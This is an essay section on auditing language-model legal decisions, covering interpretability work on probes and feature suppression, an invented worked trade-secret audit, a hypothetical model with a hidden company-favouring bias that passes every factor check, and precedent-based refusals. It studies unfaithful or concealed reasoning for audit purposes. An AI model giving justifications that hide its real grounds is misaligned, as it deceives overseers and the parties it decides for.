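The feature that best predicts a concept may be the wrong one to edit. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in a model instructed to answer deceptively. Removing features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their strong influence on the output reversed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features chosen for alignment alone reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing features chosen for alignment and how strongly they fired reversed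 17.6%. Zhang and Ashley chose their features by how they fired, so theirs might work better than features chosen for alignment alone.

A more direct way to choose features is to calculate the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a slight change in the activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that gradients correctly predicted whether suppressing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where it had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. In one example, a model had to name the language people speak in Turkey. Suppressing the feature that ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while suppressing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

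The choice of layer also matters. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 broad groups of diagnoses in real hospital discharge notes. They could read these groups at nearly every depth of 11 models, but in the Qwen family, editing worked best at about 60% to 85% of the depth. Adding the direction for the correct group raised the probability of the right answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by less than 2 in the Gemma models. In two Gemma models, a random direction did at least as well. Zhang and Ashley's best feature for F16 in Qwen3-8B is only a quarter of the way through the layers, which may be a poor place to intervene.

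The first stage of the experiment also cannot replace the second. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the features active when a model answered directly with those active after it had written a chain of thought, then suppressed the features common to both. An above-average effect on the answer was only 8% more likely when the overlap was above average, and some influential features matched nothing in the chain of thought. The five models tested included both of Zhang and Ashley's Qwen models, with autoencoders from the same public collection, so the tools for a legal version already exist.

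A feature's suppression having no effect is ambiguous evidence. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing single features never changed an image classifier's answer, perhaps because other features carried the same evidence. A failed readout is also ambiguous. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision model in which some activations affected the count of objects, although probes could barely read the count from them.

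If Marlow still wins after the auditor suppresses the best feature for F4, the auditor should suppress several more and train a new probe to check that the promise is no longer readable. Only then would an unchanged verdict be good evidence that the model had not relied on the promise. These tests require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service do not usually provide. An auditor of such a model can edit only its input.

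## A complete audit worked through, and what it would prove

Researchers have built or tested most parts of a factor-based audit separately, but nobody appears to have published a system that combines them. The audit below combines them and applies them to Case Y, the dispute between Marlow and Dent. Both the case and the results are invented, so they illustrate how the checks fit together, not how well any model would perform.

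### The record a decision must leave

Someone who has seen neither the model's output nor any outside opinion on the dispute must first list the factors in Marlow's case. The model then makes its own list, which the auditor saves before the model continues. Finally, the model gives its finding on each issue, the precedents it relies on, the factors it considers sufficient and its verdict, all in a machine-readable format.

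A bare citation would not be enough. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* imagines a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because *Marbury v. Madison*, a famous US precedent from 1803, "so dictates". The judge may honestly believe this, but a reader cannot see how the precedent bears on the dispute. "Marlow wins because of Precedent A" would be just as opaque. Bench-Capon adapts a better format from CATO, in which the explanation gives the number of each factor beside the claim it supports, names the precedents, and states why the other side's best precedent is not a counterexample. In the same spirit, a decision for Marlow could leave this record:

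| Issue | Factors and supporting passages | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information valuable | F16: a competent chemist could work out the formula from a tin | For Marlow | Precedent A, where the plaintiff won despite F16 |
| Secrecy maintained | F4: Dent signed a promise not to disclose. F6: locked cabinet, access for three employees. F10: shown to two suppliers with no request for secrecy | For Marlow | F4 outweighs F10; no precedent settles the point |
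| Confidential relationship | F4: the same promise | For Marlow | Precedent A |
| Information used | No factor; Dent admits using the formula | For Marlow | Dent's admission |
| Improper means | No factor | Not established | Not needed, because Dent used the formula in breach of confidence |

The model's verdict is for Marlow, and its stated reason is F4, the promise. Its justification also includes the claim that Precedent B does not govern the case because the defendant there had promised nothing. In practice, each passage would be an exact quotation with its location in the file.

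The example assumes that Dent admits using the formula. No CATO factor covers this admission, but because the table includes it, a reader can see that the finding rests on evidence rather than on a default like the one in the open-source version of IBP.

The record also needs an entry for every factor that is absent. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, point out that a case may lack F10 because the plaintiff disclosed nothing, because the disclosures were too few to matter, or because they took place in a public forum, in which case the stronger factor F27 applies. They also consider it safe to treat a factor as absent if a court's opinion does not mention it. An auditor cannot assume the same when a model does not mention a factor, because the omission may be an error. The model should mark each of CATO's 26 factors as present, absent, or considered and rejected,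 and give a reason for each rejection.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson distinguish three kinds of precedent. Framework precedents establish which issues a case raises, preference precedents settle which factors outweigh which, and ascription precedents guide the step from facts to factors. Precedents A and B are preference precedents. Whether two suppliers are enough for F10 is a question of ascription. In *Emery v. Marcan*, the court held that a company had not necessarily destroyed its secret by occasionally showing drawings of parts to a few outsiders for a particular purpose. Marlow's lawyer would cite *Emery* against F10, so the record should mark that factor as contested. Removing F10 would not change this verdict, since Precedent A would then require a win for Marlow, but it could overturn a verdict for Dent.

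### Two justifications for the same verdict

Suppose the same model, on another run, produces a second justification for Marlow, which is the persuasive paragraph from the start put into factor form. It lists F4, F6 and F10, omits the chemist, and gives F6, the careful guarding of the formula, as a sufficient reason for the verdict.

The auditor first checks grounding by tracing each factor to its passage, and both justifications pass. A justification that listed F12 (outsider disclosures restricted) would fail, because Marlow never asked the suppliers to keep the formula secret.

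Next, the auditor compares each justification's list of factors with the independent list to find omissions. The justification based on the promise matches the independent list. The one based on careful guarding omits F16, so it fails.

A program then tests whether the verdict follows from the findings. The complete record has a finding on every issue that IBP's tree requires, and together these findings produce a verdict for Marlow. The justification that omits the chemist has no finding on value, so the program returns no verdict. This gap is harmless because Precedent A settles value in Marlow's favour, but the auditor learns that only by restoring the missing factor. The precedents do not settle secrecy, so the model must choose that finding, and the program can only confirm that the verdict follows from the choice.

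The fourth check is consistency with the precedents. Both allow a verdict for Marlow, and F4 is a permissible reason for it, but Precedent B rules out F6 as a reason.

For the last check, the auditor deletes one passage of the case at a time and runs the model 50 times on each version. The same runs can test both justifications, because both came from that model and give different reasons for the same verdict.

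| Passage deleted | Wins for Marlow in 50 runs | Expected if F4 was sufficient | Expected if F6 was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | | |
| Dent's visitor's badge (control) | 45 | Marlow wins | Marlow wins |
| Dent's promise | 5 | Dent wins | Marlow wins |
| Cabinet and limit on access | 43 | Marlow wins | Verdict in doubt |
| Disclosure to suppliers | 50 | Marlow wins | Marlow wins |
| Chemist | 47 | Marlow wins | Marlow wins |

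The results fit the explanation that Marlow wins because of the promise, not the precautions. Marlow wins only three fewer runs without the cabinet and the limit on access, a difference that chance could easily produce, but nearly always loses without the promise. If the precautions had been enough, Marlow would have kept winning without the promise, even though the case would then have had the same factors as Precedent B, which the plaintiff lost.

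The model therefore seems to have decided the case on a permissible ground but, on one run, stated an impermissible one. The auditor should reject that justification but has no reason to reverse the verdict. The auditor also shouldn't keep asking for new reasons until one passes. Marlow can win on F4, on F6 or on both, and the precedents allow two of the three, so a model that guessed would soon give a permissible ground. The edited cases are much better evidence for F4 than a second justification from the model would be.

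### What each check can miss

| Check | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A factor with no passage behind it, such as F12 | A real passage stretched too far, such as two suppliers treated as a public forum |
| Omitted factors | The missing chemist | A factor that the independent reader also overlooked |
| Derivation of the verdict | A required issue with no finding, or a verdict that contradicts the findings | Findings that the model chose to suit the verdict |
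| Consistency with precedents | A reason that an earlier decision rules out | A false reason that the precedents happen to allow |
| Deleting facts behind factors | A stated reason that makes no difference | An influence that no factor describes |
| Changing other details, such as the parties or an attached opinion | A real reason outside the factor list, if the auditor tests for it | A real reason outside the list that nobody suspects |

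A reason outside the list can be proper. Marlow might have waited nine years before suing, and a court might hold the delay against it, although CATO has no factor for delay. The list would then need a new factor. CATO's list grew this way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson trace 14 of its factors to HYPO's dimensions and attribute the other 12 to the larger number of cases that CATO's developers analysed. An auditor can collect candidates by letting the model list any other fact it relied on, and lawyers can then decide which should become factors.

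The serious problem is an unreported reason that the law would not accept. Suppose the model favours Marlow because Marlow is a company and Dent is an individual. The justification could still cite the promise, list every factor and respect both precedents. People have long asked whether a judge's unreported reason matters if everyone can hold the judge to the stated one afterwards, and the same question applies to the model.

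### How judges decide and how they justify

Judges do not usually report how they reached their decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes an opinion as typically giving legal support for a result that the judge may have reached on other grounds. His *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) credits the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom with the most powerful defence of this view. Wasserstrom separated the logic of decision from the logic of justification. A good opinion makes the best legal case for a result and is not meant as a history of the judge's thinking.

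Science also separates how someone arrives at an idea from whether the idea is justified. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by a fire. His dream is not evidence for or against the structure, because other chemists can test the structure directly. On this view, an auditor should ask whether the promise justifies a win for Marlow and ignore how the model reached that conclusion.

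The American legal realists used the same division to attack stated reasons. Joseph Hutcheson, a Texas judge, wrote in 1929 that judges start from a "hunch", and the lawyer Jerome Frank argued a year later that they then look for cases and statutes to support it. Schauer notes that this claim need not be radical. A baseball umpire calls a strike without conscious thought but has absorbed the rules, and a judge's hunch may likewise come from long knowledge of the law. The same may be true of a model that settles on Marlow before it writes its chain of thought.

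Frank claimed, more radically, that hunches come largely from things the law refuses to recognise, such as a judge's politics, personality or view of a litigant's race or religion. Karl Llewellyn, another realist, thought judges often follow general rules, but not the "paper rules" in law books. To illustrate this, Schauer imagines a judge who always finds for the mining company, whether it is seeking an injunction against a union or defending itself against a neighbour. Anyone who knew this rule could easily predict the judge's decisions, but the opinions would never mention it.

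### How a stated reason binds

Schauer accepts that many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, but he thinks people exaggerate the importance of candour. Even so, stated reasons matter. In a part of the book called "Giving Reasons", he argues that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Likewise, a court that gives a reason commits itself, at least presumptively, to following that reason in later cases. Schauer compares this commitment to a promise, because people rely on what the court has said.

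A court can break this commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred people from property because of their race. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when state courts enforce it. Applied generally, this reasoning would have covered racially restrictive wills and the removal of trespassers for racist motives, but the Court did not extend it that far. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled. A program that recorded each reason and compared it with later decisions would detect the conflict automatically.

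Commitment also limits how later cases can be decided, which is why courts sometimes prefer narrow reasons. The reason model lets us measure this limit. In the running cases, Precedents A and B leave 20 of the 32 possible combinations of factors open. If the language model decides for Marlow on the promise alone, only 12 stay open. If it cites the promise and the security measures together, 16 stay open, so the longer reason commits it to less even though it sounds more thorough.

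A language model cannot keep such a commitment on its own, because it has no access to its earlier decisions unless someone supplies them. The organisation that runs the model has to store each decision, add it to the precedents and reject outputs that conflict with it. The commitment is therefore the organisation's, and the organisation must still keep it after replacing the model.

### A bias that obeys every precedent

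Suppose, then, that a model follows the precedents whenever they settle a case, but always finds for a company against an individual when they do not. In Case Y it finds for Marlow and cites F4. The auditor now edits the facts:

- Without the promise, Precedent B requires a win for Dent, and the model complies.
- Without the suppliers, Precedent A requires a win for Marlow, and the model complies.
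- Without the security measures or the chemist, the case stays open, and the model finds for the company, Marlow.

All these results match what F4 predicts, so the justification passes every factor-based check. The promise did affect the verdict, but only by preventing Precedent B from deciding the case. The model's preference for companies then determined the outcome.

Binding the model to its reason restrains this bias. Suppose the parties later switch roles, so that Dent owns the formula, Marlow signed the promise, and the factors are the same. The decision in Case Y ranked the promise above both the disclosure and the chemist, so Dent must now win. A defender of binding reasons could fairly say that the hidden motive has done no lasting harm, because the same rule now applies to companies and individuals.

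However, the bias still determined the rule. If the case with Dent as owner had come first, the model would have found for Marlow because of the disclosure. If the model then kept to that reason, Marlow would have lost its later claim against Dent. Both sequences are consistent, but nobody could defend a legal rule whose content depended on whether a company or an individual sued first.

The bias can also still affect decisions that the precedents leave open. Even with Marlow's win on F4 added, the precedents settle only about one in 2,700 combinations of CATO's factors. If Marlow had won on the promise and the security measures together, an individual with the promise but no security measures could still lose to a company. The bias can affect factor ascription too. A model might decide that two suppliers are too few for F10 when a company owns the secret, but enough when an individual does.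 The two cases would then have different factor lists, and the first decision might not bind the second.

Exchanging the parties' roles is also the best way to detect the bias, but only if the auditor does so before adding the first decision to the case base. If the precedents include the model's decision for Marlow, the model will follow it and find for Dent, so the test will appear to show equal treatment.

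### Why binding reasons are not enough

Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, objects to insincere reasons on other grounds in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008). Court decisions are backed by the force of the state, so the people subject to them are entitled to a justification that they can understand and, at least in principle, accept. He argues that nobody can scrutinise the grounds of a decision unless judges state them sincerely. Dent's lawyer might prepare an excellent argument that a disclosure to outsiders should outweigh a promise, but the effort would be wasted on the biased model because it never weighed the two.

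Critics of this position reply that courts sometimes have to sacrifice sincerity, for example to get people to obey controversial judgments, keep legal doctrine coherent or preserve good relations among judges. Some of these arguments apply poorly to models. A single model has no colleagues to placate, and an organisation can have it give reasons in consistent legal terms without concealing what mattered to the decision.

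Sincerity differs slightly from faithfulness. In Schwartzman's definition, a sincere speaker intends to say something and believes it, so a judge who is mistaken about their own motives can still be sincere. Faithfulness requires that the decision depended on the stated reason. This standard is more demanding but easier to apply to a model, because an auditor can test dependence without settling whether models have beliefs.

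Schwartzman also separates sincerity from candour, which requires some disclosure as well. He imagines a judge who believes either of two reasons would be enough to decide a case. If the judge states only one, the statement is sincere, but people disagree about whether candour requires disclosing the other. For a model, the equivalent question is how complete a justification must be. As in *Boeing*, an auditor needs to know both reasons to interpret the result of deleting one.

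Even if they began as rationalisations, binding reasons are enough to let people predict later decisions and to secure equal treatment for parties whose cases have the same factors. But they do little for the losing party in a case that the precedents leave open. Such cases are also the most likely to reach a court, since people seldom litigate when the law gives a clear and sensible answer, as Schauer observes of statutes. Faithfulness therefore matters most in these cases, because the model's earlier commitments do not settle the outcome.

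### Refusals and other decisions outside law

An assistant that declines a request also makes a decision and often gives a reason for it. Developers usually guide such decisions with written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using principles such as avoiding harm, and developers train it on the results. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares these principles to statutes and objects that the method has nothing like appellate review to control how models interpret them.

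In their example, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. During a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, two passengers ask to go to the lobby. The model first locks them in for their own safety. It later interprets the same laws differently and releases them, because continued confinement might do more harm than good.

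Luxi He and colleagues found, using 5,000 real-world scenarios, that rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use each made a panel of interpreters agree more often. Agreement is valuable, but it does not show that a model's answer depends on the rule it cites.

Cases could give vague principles more definite content. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) contrasts a model given only the word "fairness", which it interprets using its training data, with one also given decisions that illustrate fairness. Caputo expects the second to be more predictable. The decisions would also help an auditor, because an output can contradict a decided case but not the word "fairness" alone.

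Such a collection needs people to choose the cases, identify the relevant facts and decide the outcomes. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, divided these jobs among several groups. They began with 33 questions that people might ask an assistant about law, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data asked what the company's legal strategy should include. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts should affect the assistant's response. For the game company, these included where it operated, whether any users were minors, and whether its advertisers also collected data.

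GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question by changing one of the facts the experts considered important. The researchers plan to have members of the public rate how appropriate five possible responses to each version are: a warning that the request breaks the rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer, and a follow-up question.

The variations resemble the edits in a changed-facts audit, and public ratings would supply an expected response for each version. But while three published versions of the game company's question differ in what its advertisers do with data, GPT-4 also reworded the rest, so the company is "popular" in one, "successful" in another and "prominent" in the third. An auditor would have to remove such differences before attributing a changed response to what the advertisers do with data.

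The experts' lists would need more work before they could serve as factors. Like HYPO's dimensions, they show what to look at, but they do not always show which response a fact favours. Someone would have to decide, for instance, that the presence of minors favours caution. The five responses also fit poorly with models of precedent that assume two opposing sides. A developer could split the choice into separate issues, such as whether to answer, whether to ask for more information first, and how specific to be.

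In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines. People and language models decided whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and rated the toxicity of social media posts for two demographic groups. Those using precedents saw similar past cases, marked which ones applied, and based their decisions on those. In four of the five groups, precedents improved agreement with the group's own judgements by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. Agreement in these four groups improved significantly only when the chosen precedents determined the decision, not when the decider could depart from them.

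This is good evidence that binding precedents can make decisions match a group's views. Chen and Zhang also point out that listing the precedents used makes a decision easier to audit. But to save labour, their method does not require deciders to explain why a precedent applies. An auditor can see that a moderator relied on a particular deleted comment, but cannot tell which feature of it mattered or predict which edit should reverse the decision. A decider could also mark whichever precedents supported the result they wanted, just as a model can choose factors to fit a verdict. Requiring deciders to name a factor that each precedent shares with the case would make both problems easier to detect.

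Deciding whose decisions should count as precedents is harder. Crowd workers who rate an assistant's responses lack a court's legal authority and system of appeals. Caputo notes that when Anthropic built a constitution from public votes, the majority's principles governed the model even for users who rejected them. Giving each community its own precedents, as in Chen and Zhang's experiment, avoids some of this. But two users may then get different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to know which community's precedents apply before calling the answers inconsistent.

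Refusal decisions also lack the two opposing parties of a lawsuit. If a model overlooked the suppliers in Marlow's case, Dent's lawyer would object. When an assistant agrees to a request, nobody in the conversation represents the people whom the answer might harm. The independent factor list would have to take the opponent's place, but it could cover only what the user had written. A user who learned that being a nurse favours an answer could claim to be one, and the factor would then be grounded in the conversation but false.

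A complete public explanation could make this worse, because users who see the decisive factors in a refusal learn what to leave out of later requests. Developers may therefore have good reason to give users a short explanation and keep the full record for auditors. The short explanation should still name a reason the refusal depended on. An auditor with the full record could test that by changing the relevant fact in the request and running the assistant again.
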